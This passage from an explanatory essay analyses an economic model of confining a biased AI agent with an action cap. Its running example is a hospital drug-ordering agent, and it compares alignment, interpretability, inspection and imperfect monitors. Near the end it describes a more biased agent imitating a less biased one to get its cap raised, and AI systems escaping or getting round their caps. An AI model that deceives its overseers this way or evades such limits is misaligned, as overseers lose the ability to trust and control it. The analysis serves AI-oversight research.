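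The human doesn't know the AI's bias, b, but has beliefs about how likely each value is. The average of those beliefs, m, measures misalignment. Their variance, s², measures lack of interpretability, because a human who understood the AI better would be more certain of b. Confinement is a cap, c, on the AI's action.

Without a cap, the AI always takes θ + b and the human always loses b². On average, the loss is

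E[b²] = m² + s²

where E stands for the average. In this case alignment and interpretability are neither substitutes nor complements. Cutting s² by 0.01 saves 0.01 whatever the value of m.

A cap changes this. Take an agent with a bias of 0.2 and a cap of 80 boxes. As long as the wards need 60 boxes or fewer, it orders 20 too many. When they need more than 60, it orders 80, which is 20 too many if they need 60, exactly right if they need 80, and 20 too few if they need 100. For an AI with bias b, the average loss is

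b² × (c − b) + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ, with θ running from c − b to 1

= c × b² − (2/3)b³ + (1 − c)³/3

The product b² × (c − b) covers the states in which the AI takes its preferred action, and the integral covers those in which the cap prevents it from doing so.

Raising the cap a little makes some excessive orders larger, which adds to the loss at the rate b². It also makes some shortages smaller, which reduces the loss at the rate (1 − c)². The human doesn't know b, so she has to use the average of b², and the best cap makes the two effects equal:

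(1 − c)² = m² + s², so c = 1 − √(m² + s²)

Putting this cap into the formula for the loss gives

minimum loss = (m² + s²) − (2/3)(m² + s²)^(3/2) − (2/3)E[b³]

These results hold only if no possible bias exceeds the best cap. An AI with a larger bias would hit the cap in every state, so the formula for its loss would be different.

Bergemann and colleagues also prove that the human can't do better by asking the AI for its bias and choosing a permission set to match. The hospital would like to cap an agent with a bias of 0.1 at 90 boxes and one with a bias of 0.3 at 70. But the agent with the larger bias would claim the smaller one to get the higher cap. As long as an AI can claim any bias, a single cap does at least as well as any fixed menu of permission sets.

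### An example with two possible biases

Suppose the agent's bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, so that m = 0.2 and s = 0.1. The average of b² is (0.01 + 0.09)/2 = 0.05, and the average of b³ is (0.001 + 0.027)/2 = 0.014. The best cap is 1 − √0.05, or about 0.776, which is 78 boxes. The loss is

0.05 − (2/3)(0.0112) − (2/3)(0.014) ≈ 0.0332

compared with 0.05 without a cap. In boxes, the typical error (the square root of the loss) falls from about 22 to 18.

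If the developer could be certain that the agent's bias was 0.2, the loss would fall by about 0.0039, to 0.0293. A better-aligned agent whose bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2 has m = 0.1 and the same s of 0.1. Its loss is 0.0154, and making its bias certain to be 0.1 lowers that by about 0.0068, to 0.0087. The same reduction in uncertainty therefore lowers the loss by about 75% more for the better-aligned agent.

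Alignment and interpretability are complements in this sense, and Bergemann and colleagues prove it for all symmetrical beliefs that meet their condition. The hospital gives a better-aligned agent more freedom, with a cap of 86 boxes instead of 78, so it gains more from being sure of what the agent will do with that freedom.

However, the two are substitutes in setting the cap, because the cap depends only on m² + s². An agent that was certain to order about 22 boxes too many would get the same 78-box cap as the agent whose bias is either 0.1 or 0.3. A hospital can therefore loosen its cap after improving either one, even though each improvement makes the other more valuable.

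### Why a cap makes uncertainty more acceptable

Without a cap, each unit of variance adds one unit to the loss. With the best cap and symmetrical beliefs, it adds only c − 2m. In the first example this is 0.776 − 0.4 = 0.376, so a little extra uncertainty adds less than 40% as much to the loss as it would without a cap. The cap constrains the agent if its bias turns out to be large, and mostly does not constrain it if the bias is small.

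A designer who can use a cap should therefore accept more uncertainty in return for better average behaviour. To show this, Bergemann and colleagues assume a range of training methods, indexed by a number κ between 0 and 1. Methods with a higher κ lower the average bias but leave the designer less sure of it:

m = 0.36 − 0.10κ and s = 0.26κ^1.4

A designer who gives the AI complete freedom does best at κ ≈ 0.53, and one who uses the best cap does best at κ ≈ 0.82. The formulas imply these values at those two points.

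| | κ = 0.53 | κ = 0.82 |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias, m | 0.307 | 0.278 |
| Spread of beliefs, s | 0.107 | 0.197 |
| Loss with the best cap | 0.0565 | 0.0538 |
| Loss without a cap | 0.106 | 0.116 |

The designer with a cap accepts almost twice the spread to lower the average bias by 9%. This is worthwhile only while the cap works. If the cap disappeared after training, the designer would be worse off than if they had planned without it.

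When the average bias m is large enough, c − 2m becomes negative and extra uncertainty lowers the loss. For example, an agent known to have a bias of 0.4 causes a loss of 0.0747 under the best cap. If its bias is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5, the loss is 0.0726. An agent with a bias of 0.5 does only slightly more harm than one with 0.4, because it is usually at the cap, while an agent with 0.3 does considerably less. With symmetrical beliefs, extra uncertainty lowers the loss whenever m is above one third, and at lower values of m if the spread is already large.

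The result comes from how the model defines interpretability, so it would be odd to conclude that the pharmacist benefits from knowing less about a badly aligned agent.

### Predictable training and inspection

Reducing s in the first example replaces an agent whose bias is either 0.1 or 0.3 with one whose bias is certain to be 0.2. A developer might achieve this with a more predictable training method. An engineer who inspects a finished agent, by contrast, learns whether its bias is 0.1 or 0.3 but does not change it.

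Another result in the same paper makes it possible to value this kind of knowledge. When the person setting the limits wants only what is best for the human and knows the AI's bias, the loss is b² − (4/3)b³ for any bias below one half. That is 0.0087 for a bias of 0.1 and 0.0540 for a bias of 0.3, an average of 0.0313. The hospital loses 0.0332 when it doesn't know which agent it has, so inspection saves about 0.0019. For the better agent, whose bias is 0 or 0.2, inspection saves only about 0.0008. In general, subtracting one loss from the other gives

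value of learning the bias = (2/3) × (E[b³] − (m² + s²)^(3/2))

which is never negative. With symmetrical beliefs it rises with m, so inspection is worth *more* when the agent is worse aligned. This is the reverse of the paper's result for interpretability.

| Improvement (s = 0.1 at the start) | Loss saved when m = 0.2 | Loss saved when m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the best cap | 0.0168 | 0.0046 |
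| Making the bias certain, with a cap | 0.0039 | 0.0068 |
| Learning the bias, with a cap | 0.0019 | 0.0008 |

Alignment and confinement are substitutes here, since the cap saves much less when the agent is better aligned. This agrees with Wiener's remark that people who can't interfere with a machine had better be sure of its purpose. Alignment and inspection are also substitutes. Inspection and confinement are complements, because learning the bias is useless to a pharmacist who can't move the cap or stop using the agent.

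The paper's claim that alignment and interpretability are complements is therefore best read as a claim about predictable training. It doesn't apply to most of the explanations discussed earlier, such as a chain of thought or a reading of internal activity, which give an overseer information about an agent that already exists. The odd result about uncertainty also disappears when the overseer can inspect the agent. For the agent whose bias is either 0.3 or 0.5, learning the actual value saves 0.0039.

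If an AI does the inspecting, the value of inspection depends on that AI's own alignment. Bergemann and colleagues consider a monitor that sees the acting AI's bias and chooses that AI's permission set, but has a bias of its own. In the first example, their formulas give a loss of 0.0330 when the monitor's bias is 0.05, barely better than the 0.0332 from a single cap with no monitor. With a bias of 0.06, the loss is 0.0336, and the hospital would do better without the monitor. So a monitor can be much better aligned than either version of the agent and still be too biased to be useful.

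### What the model assumes about the AI

The trade-off in training is an assumption, and the numbers 0.82 and 0.53 follow from formulas chosen to illustrate it. In GPT-6 Astra, measured behaviour improved while the written reasoning became less informative, but OpenAI had changed several things at once. Nobody has measured m or s for any advanced model. If a training method lowered both, the designer would not have to trade one off against the other, with or without a cap.

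The model also assumes that the AI errs in only one direction. A biased agent still orders more when the wards need more, so an upper limit is enough to control it. *Friend or Foe* (2025), by Fudenberg and Liang, considers an AI that may want to hurt its designer. Such an agent could order nothing in a week when patients needed 100 boxes. An upper limit wouldn't prevent this, so the hospital would also need to set a minimum order.

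The AI in the model always knows the state, but in practice even a well-meaning AI can be wrong about it. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) treat the AI's accuracy, values and range of actions as uncertain, and don't include a cap. They find that a person should be willing to hand over every kind of decision only if the AI's values are nearly the same as hers and she fully trusts its beliefs. However, a misaligned AI can be worth using for a particular kind of decision if it knows sufficiently more than she does.

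A cap makes more AI systems worth using. A pharmacist who knew nothing about the week's needs would do best to order 50 boxes every time, for an average loss of about 0.083. An unrestricted AI system with a bias of 0.4 would have an average loss of 0.16, so she would do better without it. With the best cap, its average loss would fall to 0.0747, slightly less than hers.

### What the model assumes about the task

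Squaring the error simplifies the mathematics, but it also determines how much rare disasters count. Suppose one agent always orders 10 boxes too many, while another has no bias 96% of the time and a bias of 0.5 the other 4%. The average of b² is 0.01 for both, so both get a cap of 90 boxes. If the drug were an opioid, most hospitals would want a tighter limit on the second agent. *Random Cap* (2026), a study of caps set at random, makes the same assumptions and describes squared loss as mainly a convenience and constant bias as the more restrictive assumption. The rebate-seeking agent would violate the constant-bias assumption, because it would be biased only when buying drugs whose suppliers offer a rebate.

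The human in the model also knows how often each state occurs. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. If the bias b is one half or less, no fixed permission set does better than complete freedom, whose worst-case loss is b². Any fixed set that lets the agent respond to the state leaves the human exposed to the full bias in some state.

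Varying the limits at random can lower the worst loss. With a bias of 0.5, the worst loss under complete freedom is 0.25. The worst average loss falls to 0.1875 if the hospital fixes the order at 25 boxes a third of the time and otherwise lets the agent choose between 50 and 100. But the benefit is tiny for a well-aligned agent. At a bias of 0.2, even the best random rule lowers the worst loss only from 0.04 to 0.0393. Most of the cap's benefit in Bergemann's model therefore depends on knowing how often the wards need large orders.

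He and colleagues find that the same rule remains best when the human knows only an upper bound on the bias. A human who plans for this worst case gains nothing from a smaller spread of beliefs unless it lowers that bound.

The one-decision model may understate what confinement can preserve. In that model, an AI with a bias of one half or more is no better than a fixed order. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) shows that this changes when there are two decisions and the human can link them. She can fix the total of the two actions and let the AI divide it. An AI that wants too much of both blood thinner and antibiotic can't raise the total, but it can still use what it knows about which drug the wards need more.

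Finally, as Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge, the model is static: the human sets the cap once, from fixed beliefs. Knowledge Problem's *what transactive energy already knows*, an economist's commentary on the paper, argues for systems that keep comparing results with a target and correcting themselves. The pharmacist could do some of this. If the agent orders 50 boxes, below the cap, and the wards need 40, she can infer from that single order that the bias is 0.1. But an agent with a bias of 0.3 that expected her to check could also order 50, and keep imitating the less biased agent until she raised the cap.

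### A cap that sometimes fails

The cap in the model never fails, although OpenAI's isolation failed twice in 2026. To see what difference this makes, suppose the cap fails at random with probability f, and the AI then does whatever it likes. The loss becomes

(1 − f) × (loss with the cap) + f × (m² + s²)

The loss when the cap fails doesn't depend on where the hospital set it, so the best cap is still 1 − √(m² + s²). The average bias m and the uncertainty s therefore remain substitutes in setting the cap. They also remain complements in value, though more weakly than when the cap never fails. If the cap fails 10% of the time, making the bias certain reduces the expected loss by 0.0045 when m = 0.2 and by 0.0071 when m = 0.1.

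The case for tolerating uncertainty is less robust to failures of the cap. With a 10% failure rate, the designer's best training method shifts from κ ≈ 0.82 to κ ≈ 0.74, and it moves closer to 0.53 as failures become more common. In the example with an average bias of 0.4, uncertainty stops being an advantage once the cap fails more than about 17% of the time.

An AI with a larger bias has more to gain from getting round the cap, so random failure is the most favourable case. Suppose instead that the chance of failure is twice the bias, so that it is 20% for a bias of 0.1, 40% for 0.2 and 60% for 0.3. Making the bias certain then saves 0.0097 when m = 0.2 but only 0.0085 when m = 0.1, so alignment and interpretability are no longer complements in this example. If the chance of failure equals the bias, they are still complements, because the saving is 0.0068 when m = 0.2 and 0.0076 when m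 = 0.1. Nobody knows how much more often badly aligned systems escape their limits, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

The rule for setting the cap also changes. When failures are twice the bias, the best cap for the first agent rises from 78 boxes to 81. The cap is most likely to hold when the agent has the smaller bias, so the hospital should set it mainly for that agent. Loosening the cap is therefore right, but it doesn't restrain the more biased agent, which causes most of the loss. The hospital would gain more by making the cap harder to evade.

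A system can break some limits if it accepts a penalty. Halac and Yared (2022), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement*, study governments that can always overspend and face only limited penalties. Under a condition on how often economic shocks of each size occur, the best rule is still a simple limit, with the largest available penalty for any breach. If the penalties are weak and extreme shocks are rare, the best rule lets the government break the limit in an extreme shock and accept the penalty. A hospital could copy this by suspending its agent for a month after any order above the cap. But a suspension deters the agent only if its goals give it a reason to avoid one, so this kind of limit depends on alignment in a way that the payment software does not.
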